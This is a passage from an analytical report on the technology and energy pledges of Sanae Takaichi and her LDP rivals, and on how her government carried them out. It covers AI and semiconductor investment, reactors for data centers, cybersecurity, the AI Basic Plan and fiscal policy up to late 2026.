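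All these plans also relied on private investment, which depends on companies expecting customers. Koizumi argued in a debate that economic security would itself lead firms to invest more. Kumano replied that this reasoning applied to the Biden years, when the US government wanted supply chains to move from China to allies such as Japan, which would then export to the United States. He asked where a chipmaker like TSMC would sell its Japanese output under Donald Trump's tariffs. Japan had also promised to invest about ¥80 trillion in the United States, which could use up money that companies might have invested at home.

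Kumano aimed this point at everyone who stressed economic security, but it applies especially to Takaichi, who counted on growth as well as lower risk. He advised looking for buyers in Asia and elsewhere.

### What would power the data centers

Japan's planners had long expected electricity demand to fall with the population, but by the 2024 race, AI's need for new data centers and chip factories had led them to forecast a rise. The Japan Times (2024) reported that this was weakening opposition to nuclear power among the candidates.

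Taro Kono, then digital minister, changed his position on nuclear power most visibly. He had once wanted Japan to have no nuclear plants. On 31 July 2024 he backed restarting idle reactors and researching fusion, and he later warned that companies would take their data centers and AI investment abroad if Japan could not supply the electricity. The Taipei Times (2024) quoted him as saying "I changed my policy a little bit" and found that most of the nine candidates favored nuclear power. Arab News (2024) reported that he apparently hoped to win broader support in the party before the race.

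Kobayashi went further. He called the government's energy plan "too biased toward renewable energy" and wanted to restart, replace and build nuclear plants, according to a Japan Times report quoted in *The LDP race and the clean energy transition in Japan* (2024).

Deccan Herald reported that Ishiba alone among the candidates called for a shift from nuclear power to renewables such as geothermal energy. But a week after winning, he told the Diet that his government would use nuclear power as long as it was safe, along with geothermal energy, to meet "sharp increases in electricity demand in the age of AI". By November he was including nuclear power among the low-carbon sources that drew data centers to the regions.

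Takaichi's plan to put new reactors near data centers and industrial parks set her apart, as did the dates she gave. Her support for nuclear power did not, at least from the 2024 field. Ishiba expected data centers to move to places with clean power, while Takaichi wanted to generate power near them. Ishiba's approach suits training AI models, which can happen almost anywhere, better than services that must respond to users in Tokyo within milliseconds.

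She was also cooler toward solar power than her rivals. After her victory, Oda, Maekawa and Clark wrote in *Japan's new leader to make nuclear centre of energy strategy* that they expected her to put less emphasis on readily available renewables. Hayashi, by contrast, supported hydrogen, ammonia and the government's "GX strategic regions", one type of which is for data center clusters, so his policy was close to a continuation of Ishiba's.

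### How much was distinctive

Kobayashi's platform is the best comparison for judging how original Takaichi's was. He was Japan's first economic security minister, and she succeeded him. He was also responsible for science and space policy, so the two had dealt with many of the same officials and industries.

In his policy collection of September 2024, Kobayashi promised "bold, proactive and strategic" investment by the state in fields led by semiconductors. Much of the rest resembles what Takaichi pledged a year later:

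- a program to make Japan an "AI advanced country"
- a large increase in computing power, including data centers, and a supply of chips to support it
- development support for small reactors and fusion, with exports in mind
- stronger supply chains for perovskite solar cells
- a bill on active cyber defense by the end of the year
- Japan's first economic security strategy

Kobayashi was more specific than Takaichi on several points. He explained that he wanted chips for the data centers that AI needs. He also proposed using government purchases to help startups and new technologies grow, which would give at least some of the startups a first customer. Takaichi did not say whether she would do this.

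The two also partly agreed on fiscal policy. Kobayashi wrote that the economy takes priority over public finances and expected growth to repair the budget through higher tax revenue, but his platform had no equivalent of Takaichi's debt-ratio limit. Ishiba made the milder claim that "a sound economy is the foundation of fiscal health".

Takaichi's most distinctive contribution was to choose sectors that would lower a national risk. Kobayashi chose fields in which Japan was strong or had to become strong, including cars and finance. Takaichi, Kobayashi and Ishiba all used the term "crisis management", but only Takaichi made it the basis for choosing investments. Kobayashi used it when he argued for emergency powers in the constitution. Ishiba promised to "establish crisis management" alongside growth led by wages and investment, as his economy minister recalled in a speech to the Diet in January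 2025.

The candidates' different reasons for supporting technology investment mattered less in practice than their disagreements over how much to borrow, how far to favor nuclear over solar power and, in 2024, whether to loosen labor rules. A subsidy for a chip factory in Hokkaido or Kumamoto could count as regional revival for Ishiba, higher productivity for Koizumi and crisis management for Takaichi. Kono, Kobayashi and Ishiba all supported the cyber defense legislation that passed in 2025. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) called the policy differences among Ishiba, Takaichi and Koizumi "marginal", which is fair for chips but understates their differences on energy.

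By 2025 Kobayashi's and Takaichi's platforms had moved even closer. In a campaign leaflet, Kobayashi (2025) promised bold state investment to make Japan a "technology power" and listed economic, food, energy and medical security, which are four of the six kinds of security in Takaichi's scheme. He still gave more attention than she did to spreading the investment across the regions.

### Whether technology policy moved votes

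There is no good evidence that technology policy decided either race. Inflation and the cost of living dominated the 2025 campaign, according to AsiaNews' *Five candidates for Japan's Liberal Democratic Party leadership* (2025). Kumano's *自民党総裁選挙の5人候補の政策比較* (2025) presented the economic contest as higher wages against lower taxes, with Koizumi and Hayashi favoring higher wages. At the debate on 24 September, Takaichi backed an opposition proposal to raise the income level at which people start paying tax, according to Jiji Press' *LDP Leader Candidates Debate Economic Policies* (2025). Two days later in Nagoya, the candidates discussed wages, regional economies and support for carmakers.

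A Kyoto University survey from the same week offers some indirect evidence. The researchers questioned 2,000 people who had voted for the LDP at least once since 2019. Those who had left the party most often said that it did not value the Japanese people. Other common reasons were Ishiba's leadership, tax increases, immigration and closeness to China. Technology was not among the main reasons. The researchers estimated that two-thirds of the lost conservative votes would return under Takaichi, but only a fifth to a quarter under Koizumi or Hayashi.

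The survey is worth treating with some caution because it came from the department of Satoshi Fujii, who had briefed Takaichi on fiscal policy, and some of its wording is openly hostile to Ishiba. It also covered voters in general, while only party members and legislators could vote in the leadership race. Still, LDP legislators who feared for their seats had good reason to care which leader could win voters back.

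Kobayashi's results also suggest that technology pledges were not a major attraction. He offered a detailed technology program much like Takaichi's, yet he finished fifth of nine in 2024 and fourth of five in 2025. Kono, who made the clearest case for powering AI with nuclear energy, came eighth in 2024. Takaichi was better known than Kobayashi and had a larger conservative following, so the comparison does not rule out that her technology pledges won her some votes.

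## What her government did with the pledges

On 24 October 2025, three days after taking office, Takaichi made crisis management investment the core of her government's growth strategy in her *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 219th Session* of the Diet. She also explained how reducing risk could lead to growth, which she had not done in the campaign. She said Japan could sell its solutions to other countries with the same problems.

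She gave several of her rivals posts in the government or the party. Hayashi became minister for internal affairs and communications and joined her new growth strategy council. Koizumi became defense minister and Motegi foreign minister, while Kobayashi took over the LDP's policy council.

### Choosing the 17 strategic fields

Takaichi's ministers chose 17 strategic fields on 4 November 2025, six days before the council's outside experts first met. The first field is AI and semiconductors, and the second is digital technology and cybersecurity. The other 15 are communications, quantum technology, defense, aerospace, the ocean, shipbuilding, materials, biotechnology, drug discovery and advanced medicine, energy, fusion, disaster prevention, port logistics, food technology, and content such as anime and games.

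The government kept nearly everything on her campaign list and now named cybersecurity explicitly. The content industry, Hayashi's favorite, has little to do with national risk, but it could qualify because the government also accepted fields that promised growth through innovation. Accepting them made the list easier to agree on but weakened the best argument for the scheme, that the state would choose investments by the risk they reduce.

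The council's first meeting, on 10 November, also gave some grounds for the worry about lobbying. According to the official minutes, the 55-minute meeting began with presentations by the shipowners' association, the shipbuilders' association and Oishii Farm, a company that grows strawberries indoors. All three asked for state support, and none had any reason to say which fields should get less. The shipbuilders did have a serious case, because China had won more than 70% of the world's shipbuilding orders the year before and Japan depends on ships for its trade.

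Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, told the meeting that private investment in AI in Japan was about a hundredth of the US level, and government investment about a thirtieth. He wanted Japan to be able to develop everything at home, from chips and data centers to AI models and applications. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said he wanted to extend the multi-year funding framework for AI and chips to other strategic fields. That framework, one of the main tools of Takaichi's strategy, came from the government of her predecessor, Ishiba.

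### From the first package to the Japan Growth Strategy

The economic package of 21 November 2025 provided the first money for her pledges. In the industry ministry's part of the supplementary budget, ¥1.16 trillion went to crisis management and growth investment, and ¥1.36 trillion to relief from rising prices and support for wage increases. The investment heading covered AI, chips and cybersecurity, but also disaster recovery, subsidies for clean vehicles and work on international expositions, so it is hard to tell from the total how much went to new ideas.

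In her policy speech on 20 February 2026, after an election that gave the LDP a lower house majority of its own, Takaichi promised to end excessive austerity and underinvestment. Working groups were already drafting plans for each field, and the first draft roadmaps came out in early March.

That month, in a paper on Takaichi's economic policies, the Cabinet Office listed AI under growth investment and cybersecurity under crisis management investment. During the campaign, AI had been the first example of crisis management investment. The change makes sense, since much of what companies do with AI has no bearing on national security. But it also means the government can no longer justify all its AI spending by pointing to risk, and has to show that the projects are good investments.

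The final Japan Growth Strategy, dated 21 July 2026, describes AI as an accelerator for both kinds of investment. It contains roadmaps for 62 products and technologies, each with a target and a list of measures. The government chose these products and technologies for their value in reducing risk, their prospects in foreign markets and their novelty. It plans to revise the roadmaps as it prepares each budget.

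FACTA's *連載･経済断影／金融市場を揺さぶる370兆円の成長戦略* (2026), a column in a Japanese business magazine, criticized the plan as a collection of menus from different ministries. The roadmap for flying cars supports this criticism. It cites a forecast of a world market of about ¥200 trillion in 2040 but aims for Japanese sales of about ¥150 billion, less than 0.1% of that market.

The strategy also partly settles how to judge whether the investments have worked, which Takaichi left open in the campaign. The government intends to assess the 17 fields together as a portfolio over the medium to long term, rather than judge single projects by early success or failure. Venture investors do much the same, because a few successes can pay for many failures, but they also stop funding companies that disappoint them. A ministry that can always point to the wider portfolio will find it easier to keep a weak project going.

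### How AI and semiconductors reached ¥101.6 trillion

The government expects public and private investment in the 62 products and technologies to exceed ¥370 trillion by fiscal 2040. AI and semiconductors account for ¥101.6 trillion, or more than a quarter, as Yu (2026) reported in *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*. This AI and semiconductor investment averages about ¥7.3 trillion a year over 14 years. Ishiba had hoped for ¥50 trillion over ten years, or ¥5 trillion a year, so Takaichi raised the yearly goal by nearly half and set it over a longer period.

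The ¥370 trillion is an estimate of combined state and company investment if the government carries out its support measures. Neither total is a budget, and the government has not divided the ¥370 trillion into public and private money. FACTA reported that officials withheld a figure for public investment because they feared it would push up long-term interest rates. They did include a mechanical assumption of ¥10 trillion a year in extra state spending. If all of that went to the 62 products for 14 years, it would total ¥140 trillion, leaving about ¥230 trillion for companies to invest.

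Ishiba's plan gives another rough guide for AI and chips, since he expected the state to provide about a fifth of the total. At that ratio, ¥101.6 trillion would include about ¥20 trillion of public money, or ¥1.5 trillion a year.

#### What the yearly budgets contain

The finance ministry put Takaichi's first-year total for AI and chips at about ¥1.5 trillion, including the supplementary budget. That is roughly the average yearly pace of the ¥10 trillion plan she inherited. The industry ministry's draft budget for fiscal 2026 raised AI and chip funding from ¥333 billion to ¥1.24 trillion, which accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the increase in the ministry's whole budget. Much of the rise came from moving funding out of supplementary budgets and into the regular one. Ishiba's government had put about ¥1.5 trillion for AI and chips into a supplementary budget in late 2024.

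The request for fiscal 2026 also predates Takaichi's government. The industry ministry asked for AI and chip funding in August 2025 without naming a sum, so only the amount was undecided when she took office.

The first clear sign of an increase came in August 2026. The ministry requested ¥2 trillion for AI, semiconductors and robots in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026). The finance ministry can still cut the request, which isn't exactly comparable with earlier figures because it adds robots. Even if approved in full, it would cover little more than a quarter of the projected ¥7.3 trillion a year, so reaching the projection depends mostly on companies.

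#### What the government hopes to buy

The roadmaps focus on two uses of AI. "Physical AI" controls machines such as robots, while "vertical AI" serves one industry, such as health care or logistics. In the Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), officials argued that competition in AI was moving away from training ever larger models on web data. They thought the advantage would go to whoever could combine AI with data from factories, hospitals and warehouses, which Japan has in abundance.

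This is a sensible way for a country with much less money to avoid competing directly with American and Chinese developers. The risk is that those developers' general models will also be good at controlling robots and doing specialized tasks. Japanese companies would then be selling equipment and data to the firms they had hoped to compete with.

The government wants Japan to hold more than 30% of the world market for AI robots, worth ¥20 trillion a year, by 2040. It also aims to raise sales of chips made in Japan to ¥15 trillion in 2030 and ¥40 trillion in 2040, which would require growth of about 10% a year between those dates.

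In a talk summarized in JIPDEC's *令和8年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), industry ministry official Satoshi Terakawa described a cycle in which factories that use AI produce data, the data improves the AI, and better AI attracts more users, who need more computing power and chips. The state therefore wants to create customers for Japanese chips as well as pay for chip factories. At the November council, Takaichi had already called for using government purchases, including defense purchases, to create demand. This fills one of the main gaps in her campaign pledge, although the chip roadmap does not commit public bodies to buying a set amount.

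Some older programs have more precise tests. METI's *AI・半導体産業基盤強化フレームにおける各予算事業について* (2026) describes a research program for communications and advanced chips that aims for at least half of the technologies it develops to reach practical use. That standard would also be useful for the newer roadmaps, if "practical use" means having paying customers.

### The AI Basic Plan and safety

Takaichi inherited the AI Promotion Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025 under Ishiba. The act created an AI headquarters headed by the prime minister. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved. Her own cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025.

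The plan has four main aims: to speed up the use of AI, strengthen Japan's ability to develop it, make it more trustworthy, and prepare society and the workforce to live with it. Its overall goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world to develop and use AI. Ishiba's government had used the same slogan.

On safety, the plan relies on guidelines, international cooperation and a stronger AI Safety Institute. It does not require developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The July 2026 strategy continues in this direction. Its chapter on AI and semiconductors has only one sentence on AI risks, in which the government promises to strengthen the institute and act against false information. The chapter on self-driving cars is more practical, and in it the government promises methods for evaluating the safety of their AI.

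Takaichi's government has a safety policy that her campaign lacked, but it is a small part of an investment plan. Companies have good reasons to cooperate with an institute that can help them win customers' trust. They have less reason when a test might delay a product, and voluntary rules are weakest in those cases.

### Data centers and their power supply

Takaichi dropped her dates for new reactors almost immediately. In the October 2025 speech, she promised only "early practical adoption" of next-generation reactors and fusion. For new reactors, the November supplementary budget and the fiscal 2026 budget funded only research and development. On fusion, her economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, told the council that the government was working to demonstrate power generation in the 2030s, which was Ishiba's target.

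Noriko Endo, one of the council's experts, pointed to the worldwide development of small reactors for data centers. Another, Sumiko Takeuchi, wanted the government to take responsibility for getting more electricity from existing nuclear plants and to keep older gas and coal plants from closing. Takeuchi's advice is better suited to data centers that will need electricity before 2030.

In the roadmap for cloud services and data centers, the government promises to build up power and communications infrastructure and to support batteries and power systems for AI data centers. The roadmap does not mention putting reactors beside them. In the communications roadmap, the government wants to link data centers across the country with all-photonics networks, which carry data as light from end to end, reducing delays and energy use. An operator could then build where electricity is available and still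 serve customers in Tokyo, except with the most time-sensitive services.

The government wants the domestic cloud market to reach ¥30 trillion by 2035. It estimates that the market is now worth about ¥4 trillion and is growing by more than 20% a year. Reaching the target would take growth of about 25% a year for nine years, and the electricity supply would have to keep up with demand.

### Cybersecurity as an industry

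In cybersecurity, Takaichi inherited the active cyber defense law and added an industrial policy. The government wants Japanese cybersecurity companies to exceed ¥3 trillion in sales by 2035. It plans to use data from Japanese-made detection software to develop new products, pay for large research projects, and have government agencies buy promising products first.

The security reason for this is that a country dependent on foreign software may not be able to inspect it or fix it quickly. But Japanese products are not necessarily safer, and agencies that buy them too early could end up less secure. The government's health care plan also set a more direct target, which is for every regional core hospital to have adequate cybersecurity measures by 2030. That is closer to the original idea of crisis management investment than a sales target is, because it deals with a particular danger.

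### The end of "fiscal consolidation"

At her campaign launch, Takaichi said she had never denied the need for fiscal consolidation. Her finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, was still promising it at the council in November 2025. Another council member, the economist Takuji Aida, argued that the government should not hesitate to issue bonds for investment. He said the government can keep refinancing its bonds and does not have to repay them all from future taxes.

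Aida's side largely won. The basic economic and fiscal policy of 21 July 2026 no longer contains the term "fiscal consolidation" and centers on a steady fall in the debt-to-GDP ratio, according to News On Japan's *Japan Sets Investment Strategy*. DIGITIMES's *高市早苗鬆綁財政框架 370兆日圓布局AI、半導體等17大產業* (2026) described this as moving away from the primary balance and allowing short-term deficits to support investment over several years.

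The same policy aims for real growth above 1% and nominal growth above 3%. It does not include the ten-year doubling of the economy reported during the campaign. At 3% nominal growth, doubling would take about 23 years.

Nine days later, the cabinet created a "Strong and Prosperous Japan" investment quota under which ministries can request funds without an upper limit, as JST reported in *Cabinet approves basic guidelines for FY2027 budget formulation* (2026). On the same day, the government's Administrative Reform Promotion Council decided to abolish a rule that limited funding for new multi-year funds to about three years. Companies planning a chip factory need longer-term certainty about funding, but the old rule gave the finance ministry a regular chance to ask whether a fund was still worth having.

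#### The fiscal 2027 requests

Ministries asked for a record ¥143.1 trillion for fiscal 2027, 16.8% more than a year earlier, according to Jiji Press' *Japan FY 2027 Budget Requests Hit Record 143 T. Yen* (2026). Most of the rise comes from moving regular items out of supplementary budgets. The initial and supplementary budgets from Takaichi's first year total ¥140.6 trillion, so the comparable increase is only about ¥2.5 trillion. The final figure could be higher, because ministries left the amounts for defense and many other items blank.

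Requests under the new investment quota came to ¥12.2 trillion, about half of it from the industry ministry. The Standard reported in *Japan budget requests swell to pandemic era scale under Takaichi agenda* that debt costs were three times as large, at ¥36.6 trillion. The yield on ten-year government bonds had reached 3% for the first time since 1996. The finance ministry raised the interest rate it assumes in the budget from 3.0% to 3.8%, after raising it from 2.0% the year before.

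These rates matter for the debt rule. The average rate on Japan's debt is still well below 3.8%, because many old bonds pay very little. If it eventually reached 3.8% while the economy grew by 3%, and debt was 200% of GDP, the government would need a surplus before interest payments of about 1.6% of GDP to keep the debt ratio steady. That would leave no room for extra investment, and the debt rule would become as strict as the one it replaced.

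Saisuke Sakai, an economist at Mizuho Research Institute, told Reuters that markets wanted "proof that higher spending will translate into stronger growth". He also called for reforms to deal with shortages of labor, land and energy. This applies especially to data centers and chip factories, where more public money will mostly raise construction prices if there are too few builders and power lines.

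Takaichi tried to reassure investors in July, when the cabinet approved the budget guidelines, by promising to review subsidies and funds, set firm priorities and communicate openly with the market. She later told the Yomiuri newspaper that she aimed to keep new bonds at around ¥40 trillion, roughly the level of fiscal 2025. That is a concrete limit, and more useful to investors than a promise about the debt ratio in later years. It will be harder to keep if she also cuts taxes, as she announced at the opening of the autumn Diet session (Ziegler, 2026, *Japans Premierministerin kündigt Steuersenkung und höhere Staatsinvestitionen an*).

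*Japan Economy at Growth Turning Point* (2026) reports that the government's draft budget policy of 24 November still described the economy as at a turning point for growth. The cabinet is due to settle the fiscal 2027 budget at the end of December.

### Pledges, actions and status

| Pledge or reported aim | What the government did | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI and semiconductors from research to commercialization | Ranked them first of 17 fields; continued Ishiba's funding framework; sought ¥2 trillion for fiscal 2027, including robots | Under way; increase not yet approved |
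| Install new reactors near data centers in the late 2020s | Funded research; dropped the date | Very unlikely to supply power this decade |
| Use a fusion reactor in the mid-2030s | Made fusion a strategic field; kept the target of a demonstration in the 2030s | In development |
| Respond to cyberattacks | Inherited the active cyber defense law; added targets for the domestic industry and hospitals | Under way |
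| Stabilize and reduce the debt-to-GDP ratio | Made the ratio the central fiscal target | In force; higher interest rates are making it harder to meet |
| Double the economy within a decade | Set a goal of nominal growth above 3% | Replaced by a lower goal |
| No campaign pledge on AI safety | Adopted the AI Basic Plan; promised a stronger AI Safety Institute | Mostly voluntary |
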